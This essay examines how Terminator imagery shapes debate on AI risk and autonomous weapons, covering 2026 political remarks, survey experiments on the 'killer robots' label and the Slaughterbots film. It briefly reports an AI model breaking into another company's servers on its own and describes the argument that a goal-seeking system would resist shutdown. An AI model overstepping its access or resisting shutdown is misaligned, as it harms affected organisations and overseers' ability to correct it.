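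The comparison with Mars also assumes that people will have time to deal with the problem once it is close. The institute answered that some safety problems might take decades to solve, so researchers should start well before anyone switches on a dangerous system. It also wrote at the time that most people worried about superhuman AI guessed it was at least decades away, so the two sides were closer on timing than the joke implies. Events have since moved faster than both expected, and eleven years after Ng's remark, a model broke into another company's servers on its own.

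Dropping the robot imagery would do less to answer the dismissal in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The article describes the idea that an intelligent computer will do anything to survive as a trope that has become almost "a natural law of science fiction", and asks why an AI would want to take over the world. This criticism targets the part of the plot closest to AI risk researchers' own argument. They reply that a system needn't seek power for its own sake, because it needs only a goal and enough understanding to see that it can't achieve the goal while switched off. People can reasonably disagree about how far real systems will pursue goals in this way, but that disagreement is about AI and would exist without Cameron's film.

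### What politicians and company heads said in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticised some of the people who share his concerns about AI. He wrote that "some of the least sensible voices" had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable. His essay begins with a scene from *Contact*, a film about a message from aliens, so he evidently doesn't object to science fiction itself.

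By September, Amodei was saying "We need to slow down" in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and accusing his industry of having lied about the risks for too long. The same month, an Anthropic safety researcher warned that the company believed AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. The Information covered the warning under the headline *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, although the words quoted from it don't refer to robots or films.

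President Donald Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" on 14 September, according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). In a clip that circulated the next day, he was asked about AI going rogue and replied that there would always be something to stop it: "a little gear, boom. We don't like the robot" (quoted in Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026)). On 21 September he mocked people who say "that robots are going to attack us", as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports. In the same post he promised to encourage "SUPER INTELLIGENCE", his administration's new name for AI and a term that researchers worried about AI have long used for what they fear.

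Vice President JD Vance has used fiction both to warn people about AI and to reassure them. On 18 September, CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) reported in its headline that he was warning of "Frankenstein". Less than two weeks later, after a White House meeting with technology companies, Vance said that many Americans hear about AI and think of Skynet, with terminators taking over the nuclear weapons and robots killing people. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) quotes him as saying, "And that's just not gonna happen."

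Vance took some AI risks seriously. He called hacking the most obvious harmful use of advanced models so far, and he criticised developers who were careless about their products. But he described models that "enable hackers to hack into systems", which means people misusing a tool. The break-in at Hugging Face involved neither an android like the one in the film he rejected nor a human hacker directing the attack. Vance left out the risk that the Future of Life Institute has been trying to describe, which is a system acting by itself through computers.

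Commentators made similar points that month. Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, began *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026) with a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. The headline refers to Terminators in response, though the quoted warning does not mention them. The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026) granted that the genre sometimes predicts the future, but denied that people today are "living in the plot of The Terminator".

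### Does disowning the film protect credibility?

Disowning the film does not seem to have protected advocates from ridicule. Yudkowsky was complaining about the Terminator comparison in 2018 and Piper rejected it in 2021, yet in September 2026 the president, the vice president and at least two opinion writers or their editors all dismissed AI risk by mentioning robots or Terminators. They may never have heard the disclaimers, or they may have ignored them because the robot is easier to laugh at.

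The Information's headline suggests that advocates can't avoid the comparison by not mentioning the film. An Anthropic employee said that AI could kill all humans, and an editor added the Terminator reference. This supports skluug's guess that people find the film silly largely because machines exterminate humanity in it. Advocates who say AI could do this will sound like the film whatever else they say, and the only sure way to avoid that is to warn of something less than extinction.

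The disclaimers may still have helped, since nobody knows how much worse the ridicule would have been without them. They may also have worked on a different audience from the one that Trump and Vance address. A machine-learning engineer or an official with half a minute for a stranger's idea might well be put off by "basically, yes, like the Terminator" but might listen to an argument about goals and shutdown. Piper and Yudkowsky were trying to keep such people listening, and a politician's speech is poor evidence of whether they succeeded. Experiments on films and attitudes can measure the effect on ordinary survey respondents, but they seldom include the few specialists whose opinion of the field matters most.

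Flatly denying the Terminator comparison also gives up the useful part of the story. Vance and the Future of Life Institute agree that armies of evil robots are not the danger. The institute goes on to say what the danger is, but a listener who hears only the denial could take it as the same reassurance Vance gives.

In his remark about the little gear, Trump imagined a single robot with a stop mechanism, which is a fair response to the image of a killer robot. In *Terminator 2*, the people in charge of Skynet also try to shut it down, and their attempt starts the war. An advocate who has renounced the film can still explain why a capable system might resist being switched off, but without the best-known example. It seems better to object to the image, as the Future of Life Institute does, and to use the plot when somebody else brings up the film.

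## Whether the label or the films change public opinion

Opponents of a ban accused campaigners of using the words "killer robots" to scare the public, and people who warn about AI complain that the Terminator makes the public laugh at them. Both complaints assume that a name or a film can change what people think. Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people different versions of a question and compare the answers. A difference too large to be chance must then come from the wording.

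Public opinion also matters to the Campaign for a legal reason. The Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, covers situations that no treaty deals with, and one of its standards is the "public conscience". Human Rights Watch invoked it in *Losing Humanity*, arguing that many people find the idea of killing by machine shocking and that states should take their views into account. The argument would be much weaker if a slogan had produced the shock.

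### A poll with two wordings

In 2013, soon after the Campaign's launch, Carpenter added questions about autonomous weapons to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, matched on gender, age, race, income, education, party and other characteristics. She published the results in openDemocracy as *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* Of all respondents, 55% opposed letting machines decide whom to target, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed. Another 26% were at least somewhat in favour, and 18% were unsure. In a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

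Military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed to autonomous weapons than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. A sample of 1,000 can't have included many active-duty troops, but the result doesn't fit the idea that only people who learned about weapons from Hollywood were worried.

Carpenter built a wording test into both questions, partly to answer Greg McNeal's charge that the Campaign relied on scare tactics. In the first question, half the respondents read a dry description of autonomous "weapons" and the other half read about "lethal robots". In the second, half heard of "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and half of the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording changed the answers to both questions only slightly, within the margin of error. Carpenter concluded in Duck of Minerva that people feared killer robots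 because the weapons were scary, and that the label contributed little to that fear.

The test of the slogan "killer robots" was fairly weak because the phrase appeared only in the second question, after respondents had read a description of the weapons and given their opinion of them. Someone who has just stated strong opposition is unlikely to change their mind because of the campaign's name. The first question was a cleaner test, but it tested the phrase "lethal robots", which campaigners don't use as their slogan and which sounds closer to the language diplomats use.

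Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. In the 500 comments she had sorted when she published, the most common objection was that machines can't judge a situation as well as a person can. Others mentioned accountability, empathy and mechanical error, and a good number called the idea frightening or repulsive. One person who was unsure worried about "the terminator in real life", but few brought up films. Most of these reasons resemble the Campaign's legal arguments, which supports Carpenter's view that campaigners were drawing on an existing concern. Still, people often don't know where their worries come from. Someone who first learned to distrust machines from a film might well explain it by saying that computers make mistakes.

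A reader of Carpenter's post suggested the opposite danger, that the label would make a serious subject sound like a comic book. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to check both possibilities and had found little effect either way. But if the label alarmed some people and amused others, the two effects could cancel out in the averages.

### How large an effect the test could have missed

A difference "within the margin of error" can be consistent with a sizable effect. Suppose that 55% of people oppose the weapons and that 500 people get each wording. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two groups would vary by chance, is the square root of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500, or about 3.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points. Even if the two groups gave identical answers, the label could therefore be raising or lowering opposition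 by up to about 6 points.

The test can reliably detect only effects larger than the 6-point threshold for significance. If the label truly raised opposition by 6 points, the measured difference would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time, and the researcher would report no significant effect. Statisticians usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points here.

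| True effect of the label | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 16% |
| 5 points | about 36% |
| 7 points | about 60% |
| 9 points | about 82% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, Carpenter would have needed about 4,300 people for each wording.

The test is decent evidence against the strong form of McNeal's charge. If the slogan had created most of the opposition, removing it would have lowered the figure by far more than 9 points. The test can't distinguish a small effect from none. A shift of 3 points could decide a close referendum, but governments in Geneva aren't bound by referendums, and some of the most important governments opposed a treaty while most of their citizens disliked the weapons.

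### Asking about films first

Carpenter and Kevin Young, a political scientist at the same university, published a fuller analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half afterwards. If films make people more afraid of the weapons, those reminded of the films first, which political scientists call "priming", should have been more opposed.

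Young and Carpenter found that people who were asked about science fiction films first were not, on average, more opposed to autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" had no significant effect either. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than other people, and asking about the films first increased opposition among the keenest fans only.

The 2018 article probably uses the same survey as the 2013 posts. Both describe a survey of 1,000 Americans, and Young and Carpenter mention an earlier exploratory analysis that gave the same result on the label before they adjusted for other factors. If so, the posts and the article report the same wording test, which the article analyses more carefully, and the calculation above applies to both.

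Fans chose to watch science fiction, so they may also differ from other people in age, how closely they follow technology, or other ways that could explain their greater opposition overall. But the order of the questions was random for fans too, so their stronger reaction after the film questions is better evidence that thinking about the films affected their answers.

The finding also comes from a small group. If the heaviest viewers made up a quarter of the sample, each half would contain about 125 of them. The margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, and the smallest reliably detectable effect about 18. An effect that reaches significance in so small a group is either very large or, more often, exaggerated by chance. The test would be worth repeating with a few thousand science-fiction fans before anyone relies heavily on the result.

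The prime, a list of film titles, was also much milder than the picture of a metal skeleton above a news story that critics complain about. And both tests measured whether people opposed the weapons, while Rosert and Sauer, and Stuart Russell, complain that the imagery makes people think the weapons don't exist yet. Someone could strongly oppose killer robots and still believe that they are 30 years away. To test the complaint, researchers could show one group a still from *The Terminator* and another a photograph of the Harpy, then ask both whether any army has such a weapon today.

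### Arguments that move people more than a name

Opinion on autonomous weapons is easy to shift in other ways. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked another American sample a version of Carpenter's question and then varied the circumstances. Some respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops, some that they were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

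Carpenter objected to Horowitz's experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that researchers should ask people what they think as neutrally as possible and let them explain, because leading questions can produce almost any answer. She also thought the scenarios were one-sided, since none had the weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians. Had she primed people with robots that turned on their masters, she wrote, Horowitz would have been the first to complain. More fundamentally, she argued that a conscience is supposed to hold out against convenience. Most people will set their moral concerns aside for something, in her view, and an experiment that stresses military advantage measures when they will do so.

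Horowitz replied on the same site that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed, and he expected such scenarios to increase opposition. He also doubted that any question is neutral. Few Americans had thought about autonomous weapons, so their first answers might be what the political scientist John Zaller calls "non-attitudes", given on the spot and easily changed. A pacifist who dislikes all weapons would also count as an opponent of autonomous ones. A longer version of his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, added that weighing consequences can be part of a moral judgement. Carpenter answered in the comments that she objected to what he had inferred from this survey experiment, not to survey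 experiments in general.

Carpenter's argument about the Martens clause is stronger, because people may accept a weapon they have been assured is necessary even if the idea of it shocks them. But Horowitz's method is more useful for judging the imagery. People usually encounter autonomous weapons in an article with a robot at the top or a speech by an official who promises to keep soldiers safe, and rarely in a neutral question. Neither researcher tested a robot picture against such a promise, which would have most closely matched the real contest between the Campaign and its opponents.

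Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit. Without added context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was noticeably higher than Carpenter found, but Horowitz considered the results broadly similar and took that as a reason to trust the experiment.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, found the largest shifts in opinion. It surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-backed force in Nigeria that had located a suspected insurgent camp in a village. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot chose the target or an autonomous drone that chose its own. Some participants also learned how often each type had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations.

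When people had no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it about doubled when both drones carried the same risk, which implies support of about 13%. The odds rose another tenfold when the piloted drone was slightly more likely to hit civilians, which implies roughly 60%. A much larger advantage in accuracy added little more support, so a sizeable minority seem to object to the autonomous drone however well it performs.

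This effect is more than 40 points, while the label effect is probably smaller than 9. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Rosendorf and his colleagues asked people to choose between two drones for a strike that was going to happen anyway, while Carpenter asked whether people opposed the weapons at all. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a government with convincing evidence of accuracy could move opinion much further than campaigners could by changing their name.

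Films might still affect opinion indirectly, by shaping how often people expect autonomous weapons to make mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the piloted drone about 37%. *Algorithmic Aversion?* mentions popular culture as one possible source of the belief that robots run amok. If that is right, decades of films have led people to overestimate how often machines go wrong, and therefore to oppose the weapons. The experiment didn't test where the belief came from. In their written answers, participants said the software wasn't advanced enough to tell a civilian from a fighter, a reasonable belief in 2022 with or without the films.

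The same project's results are discouraging for Rosert and Sauer's advice to put human dignity first. Of another 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and by a piloted one. Moral objections were more common than objections about dignity, with 41% thinking that killing by computer program was less ethical. People who cared more about dignity tended to prefer the human pilot, but many gave up that preference when the autonomous drone was somewhat more accurate.

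These results all come from Americans who read about insurgents. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and described the enemy as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China, but information about errors had similar effects in all four countries. The type of enemy had no significant effect.

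Some opposition is also firmer than these experiments might suggest. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two large American election surveys to sort people by the reasons for their views. Moral conviction was common, but some people's views depended on consequences, above all on whether the weapons would protect civilians. These findings are consistent with both Carpenter's emphasis on conscience and Horowitz's emphasis on context in their exchange on Duck of Minerva ten years earlier.

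### Polls in other countries

The Campaign commissioned several international polls from the market research company Ipsos. The table compares them with the two American surveys.

| Poll | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| United States, published 2016, no added context | 48% | 38% | 15% |
| 23 countries, January 2017 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| 26 countries, December 2018 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
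| 28 countries, winter of 2020–21 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

Human Rights Watch (2019) published the full question from December 2018. It described "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention, unlike drones, for which humans make those decisions. It did not use the words "killer robots", so most people will oppose the weapons even when the question leaves out the slogan, though some respondents had presumably heard it elsewhere. The question also mentioned that the United Nations was reviewing the "legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which could have suggested to respondents that something was wrong with them.

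Among the opponents, 66% chose the reason that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% chose a lack of accountability. Moral reasons were much less common in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, where Americans answered in their own words and mostly talked about mistakes. The results probably differ because Ipsos gave people a list of reasons that included crossing a moral line.

Opposition was 78% in Turkey and 74% in South Korea and Hungary, but only 52% in the United States. If Hollywood films were the main cause, we might expect the United States to rank near the top. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because audiences everywhere watch the same films, and countries also differ in how they feel about their armies and how much they stand to gain from the weapons. Opposition was only 41% in Israel, which develops such weapons, and 37% in India.

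Human Rights Watch read the rise from 56% to 61% as a sign that public sentiment was hardening. Part of the rise could come from the three countries Ipsos added and from small changes to the question. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), based on 20,505 adults, found no further increase two years later.

Results for individual countries changed far more. Between January 2017 and December 2018, opposition rose 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell 10 in Russia. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) gives the accuracy of a national sample of 500 as plus or minus 5 points, so sampling error can't explain swings of more than 20. The Campaign had the same name throughout. Either the small changes to the question mattered a lot or, as Horowitz argued, many people have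 no settled opinion and answer differently from year to year.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most recent large survey, which covers military uses of AI more broadly. In January 2026, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated six uses, from software that gives advice in non-lethal tasks to weapons that kill without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. Drones with some autonomy had by then been used in combat in Ukraine for years, so familiarity with them had evidently not made fully autonomous killing acceptable.

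Among the other opinions Jungherr and colleagues measured, a belief that AI in general is beneficial best predicted support, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who objected in principle to machines that kill were more likely to oppose fully autonomous lethal force, but their views of the other uses differed little from everyone else's.

The researchers were surprised to find that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They had expected these people to be less supportive. If the Terminator turned people against military AI by making them afraid of AI, the relationship should have gone the other way. The researchers suspect that some people see a dangerous technology and want their own side to have it, which is a fairly common way of thinking about weapons. However, these are correlations, and the survey had no questions about films.

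### What one film does to its viewers

Few researchers have shown people a whole film about a robot and measured the effect. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students (41 women, average age 21) to watch one of two films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is also near-future science fiction, but it doesn't involve robots and is about a man who says he has built a time machine.

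Afterwards, students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what such a robot could do for an elderly person. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and almost as large when they answered again online about two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use a robot themselves or get one for a relative. The estimated difference was 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds.

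Appel and colleagues stress an indirect effect instead. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better into their own lives, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Random assignment tested only the first step. The other two are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have scored higher on all three measures. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of the robots may have put some students off, which would explain why overall willingness hardly changed.

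The study had only 56 students and used a gentle film about a burglar and a helpful robot, so it can't show how a film about a murderous robot would affect viewers. The researchers say that a story about dangerous technology might have produced more negative results. Still, the pattern suggests that a viewer could come out of *The Terminator* with a very clear idea of what an autonomous weapon looks like and the same opinion of such weapons as before. This is only a guess, but it would fit Young and Carpenter's finding that film reminders didn't change most people's opinions, and the complaint that people picture the wrong machine.

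Viewers may also discount what they see in science fiction, though not completely. Appel and his colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people read stories containing true and false information and then took a general-knowledge quiz. They used information from the stories in their answers, but less so when the story had a fantastic setting.

Dystopian fiction has shown clearer effects on political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. There was no sign that the stories reduced trust in politics or confidence that citizens can influence it, which is the effect most people would have predicted. A study that measured only trust would therefore have missed the stories' effect. Experiments on killer robots may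 have the same problem, since they have mostly measured support and opposition, and the films could be changing something else.

### Viewing habits and opinions about AI

Many more studies use surveys, which are cheap to run, to ask people how much science fiction they watch and what they think of a technology. The results are mixed. Young and Carpenter found that science fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Other American surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable to AI and to gene editing.

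These results may not contradict each other. A person can look forward to AI that diagnoses diseases and dislike AI that chooses whom to kill, and science fiction contains plenty of both. But people who already find technology exciting are more likely to watch films about it, so their excitement could lead to the viewing rather than result from it. Controlling for age, education and politics helps a little, but it can't remove the effect of an existing interest in robots that nobody has measured.

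The same caution applies to polls about AI risk. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported in October on a survey in which more than 90% also considered it important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI. The survey came less than three months after the break-in at Hugging Face and weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. The films, the news and the warnings would all tend to raise fear of AI, so a single poll can't separate their effects.

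### Forty years of films

Every experiment described here compares people who have just had one more reminder of killer robots with people who haven't, and both groups grew up with the films. Young and Carpenter asked half their sample about science fiction first, but the other half had also known about the Terminator for years. If the films had frightened everybody in 1984 and the fear had lasted, they would still have found no difference between the groups. Campaigners can therefore conclude from a null result that using the label once more does little, but not what public opinion would be if the films had never existed.

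Interviews are less precise than experiments, but they can show what people have absorbed. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after chatbots had become common. None was studying science or technology. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

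Many students described the bad future through films, and many of them thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third gave a title and left the interviewer to fill in the rest. One student's whole answer was "Like the Matrix!" Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so the others had evidently picked up the stories without seeking them out. The students found the good future much harder to describe. They hoped for better health care and safer work but could give little detail, and few could think of a film that would help.

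The students didn't usually repeat the films' plots when they said what they expected to happen. They treated the films as exaggerations but thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction affects what people can imagine more than what they predict. An opinion poll would miss most of this effect, because a student who can picture robots hunting people through ruins but thinks it unlikely may give the same answer as one who has never pictured it.

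Sixty students in one city are a narrow group, and people asked to imagine the worst will naturally describe the most dramatic story they know. The interviews also can't establish that the students would have described a better future if Hollywood had made more optimistic films. Terrible futures may just be easier to describe, since a war against robots makes a more obvious story than a well-run hospital.

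Researchers could better estimate the effect of decades of films by following the same people over many years, or by comparing places where the films arrived at different times. Both would be difficult. The generation that saw *The Terminator* in the cinema has also lived through home computers, the internet, drone warfare and chatbots, and it would be hard to find a country that was exposed to the films but not to these technologies.

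## Slaughterbots and whether a realistic film avoids the problem

If the Terminator is a poor example because no army would build one, campaigners could show people a weapon that an army might build. Stuart Russell tried this in 2017. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled a very senior US Defense Department official telling him with a straight face that, according to the department's experts, there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell hadn't been worried about that. He decided that if this official had misunderstood, probably everyone else had too, and that a video would make the danger clear.

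Russell wrote a one-page outline, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the production. Space Digital, the production company, rewrote the story until little of the outline remained. *Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes. The head of an invented arms company demonstrates on stage a drone that fits in his palm and carries a camera, face-recognition software and a small explosive charge. It blows a hole in a mannequin's skull. He promises that $25 million worth of these drones could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use them to murder politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell appears and explains that the technologies already exist but that people can still prevent this future.

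The drones in the film don't look human and have no desires of their own. People choose the victims, and the drones find them. The film's argument also differs from the one campaigners first put to Russell. Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch wrote to him in 2013 about robots that might shoot children playing with toy guns. The film instead shows his main fear, which is accurate weapons in huge numbers. He told Crowder that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees, and that an army could similarly kill many more people if it no longer needed a person for each killing.

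### Who saw it

Russell screened the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at an event the Campaign held on the first day of the government experts' first meeting. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, calls it "central" to the media coverage over the next two weeks. Scharre's article about it, published on 22 December, reports over 2 million views. In Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the makers claimed over 70 million views but didn't explain how they had counted them.

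The Campaign got some of the credit and blame for the film. The introduction to Lee's *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, a debate between two academics, attributes the film to the "Campaign Against Killer Robots", which gets both the film's maker and the Campaign's name wrong.

### The dispute with Paul Scharre

The best-known criticism came from Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Writing in *IEEE Spectrum*, he judged that the film worked well as propaganda and failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban (CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) carries the opening). He agreed that the technology existed. But he thought the film depended on four doubtful assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints:

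- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No defence against them will work.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Russell, Max Tegmark and two co-authors replied in the same magazine in January 2018. In a further response (CNAS, 2018), Scharre observed that the two sides agreed about what engineers could build. They disagreed about what governments and other institutions would do with it, and the wars since then provide some evidence on that.

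### Could anyone build it?

Russell told Crowder that he and his colleagues could probably build, in a few months, a single drone that flew into a building, recognised someone and handed them a rose. A wartime crash programme might produce a miniature, mass-produced weapon in under two years. The weapon wouldn't need to be very reliable, because an attacker who launches thousands of drones can accept losing half of them. The explosive is plausible too. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

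The computer was a bigger obstacle. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin noted in 2018 that the best self-driving systems used about 500 watts and weighed kilograms. He expected a version on a chip to take at least five to ten years. That estimate looks reasonable, since the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in 2026 ran on a minicomputer. However, steering a drone to a target is easier than finding a particular face in a crowd.

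Most of the small drones in today's wars are still piloted. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that there are at least tens of thousands on the front lines in Ukraine, mostly controlled remotely, and that they don't really cooperate with each other. According to *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pilots steer by radio or fibre-optic cable and at most let AI handle the final stretch. The table separates the types that people often confuse.

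| Type of drone | Who chooses the target | Use in war |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | A pilot, who steers to the end | Very common in Ukraine |
| Piloted, with AI for the final stretch | A pilot, before the software takes over | In use in Ukraine |
| Autonomous, attacking alone | Software | The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia |
| Autonomous, cooperating in a swarm | Software, with the drones sharing out the work | One disputed kind of claim, from Gaza in 2021 |
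| The swarm in *Slaughterbots* | Software that matches faces to a list | None reported |

In the *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, published by the film's makers, Jones (2021) reports that Israel used a swarm in Gaza to "find, select and attack" Hamas militants. This description doesn't establish how much the operators still decided.

About three years after the film came out, a critic in the discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that nobody seemed to be openly developing such drones, and suggested they might not be so easy to make or so useful. The LessWrong post answers part of this well. A battlefield drone must tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and decoys, and get past defences, and armies still need people for that. A drone sent to kill civilians at random would need to do much less. The shortage of autonomous drones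 in Ukraine is therefore weaker evidence against the film than it seems, though the film's drones pick out individuals, which is harder than killing at random.

### Would governments mass-produce it?

Russell and his co-authors argued, in Turchin's summary, that states might have good reasons to build large drone armies. States have built them, but mainly to attack soldiers and equipment, and Scharre had doubted only that governments would build them for mass killing. Peter Lee, a specialist in military ethics, had expected the film's weapon to cost too much for most armed forces. *Drones* (2024), a post on DSHR's Blog, estimates that the war in Ukraine has since cut the cost of a precise strike by a factor of 10 to 100, but says the war had not yet produced slaughterbots.

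The wars have also partly contradicted one of Russell's predictions. He told Crowder that an attacker who wanted tens of thousands of drones couldn't use human pilots and would have to make them autonomous. Russia and Ukraine found enough pilots, but they don't fly all their drones at once. An attack on half a city would require flying close to all of them at once, so his point holds for the scenario in the film.

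The price in the film is harder to defend. Turchin found small camera drones on sale for $30. At that price $25 million buys about 830,000, enough to kill half of a city of 1.7 million if every drone kills someone. But toy drones don't carry explosives, and they fly only a kilometre or two, so somebody would have to bring them close to the victims. A commenter on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* assumes an attack drone costs $500, in which case $25 million buys 50,000, and some would miss. An attack on that scale would still be a catastrophe, but the arms dealer in the film was exaggerating. Russell half admitted this by answering "Well, of course, he would say that" when Crowder asked whether the character's boasts were salesmanship.

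### Could anyone stop it?

Scharre thought the film's claim that nobody could defend themselves was a "farce". The American government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones, and "something as simple as chicken wire" would defeat the ones in the film. Russell knew of no effective defence. He said the navy had a laser, but it needed to stay on one fairly large drone for quite a while. Turchin sided with Russell, arguing that good protection is possible only for a few people and a short time, since a city's population can't live in its basements.

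The war in Ukraine suggests that Scharre and Russell were each partly right. Jamming works well enough that pilots now use fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. Software that takes over near the target also helps a drone finish an attack after it loses its signal. Turchin had expected jamming to push armies towards autonomy in this way. The defences Scharre described exist, but they also give armies a reason to build something closer to the weapon Russell described. This evidence doesn't show how a city would cope with thousands of small drones hunting its residents.

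### Would terrorists use it?

Scharre was less reassuring about terrorists than his headline suggested. He thought governments could keep military-grade swarms out of terrorists' hands, but that nothing could stop people from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Within weeks of his article, attackers sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and others used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. In comments published by DSIAC, a US military research service, he predicted larger, more autonomous attacks and eventually cooperating swarms. He still doubted that such groups could cause mass destruction.

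The later cases that Jones lists involve piloted drones. One carrying explosives failed to kill Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in November 2021, and Mexican cartels have attacked rivals and security forces with them. Russell had expected this. He told Crowder that someone with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", because autonomy becomes useful only with many more drones. Lee objected that terrorists already have cars and guns, which are cheaper and which no government will ban. That is a good reason to expect few such attacks by terrorists, but it doesn't apply to a state that wants to kill large numbers of particular people.

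### Would a treaty help?

Russell's case for a treaty doesn't depend on stopping every terrorist. He compared it to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the convention keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies have to check who places big orders. Steve Wright, a campaigner who debated with Lee, likewise thought a ban would mainly limit stockpiles.

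The drone in Zaporizhzhia is an awkward example for this plan because Russia can get its computer through resale markets. Getting hundreds of thousands of computers that way would be much harder, so the example casts more doubt on whether the plan could stop single attacks than on whether it could prevent mass production.

Scharre also asked whether a ban would cover the weapon in the film, because the weapon picks its targets fairly precisely. This was a serious weakness in 2017, because the Campaign talked mostly about weapons that kill the wrong people. The Campaign now demands a ban on targeting people, which would clearly cover the drones in the film.

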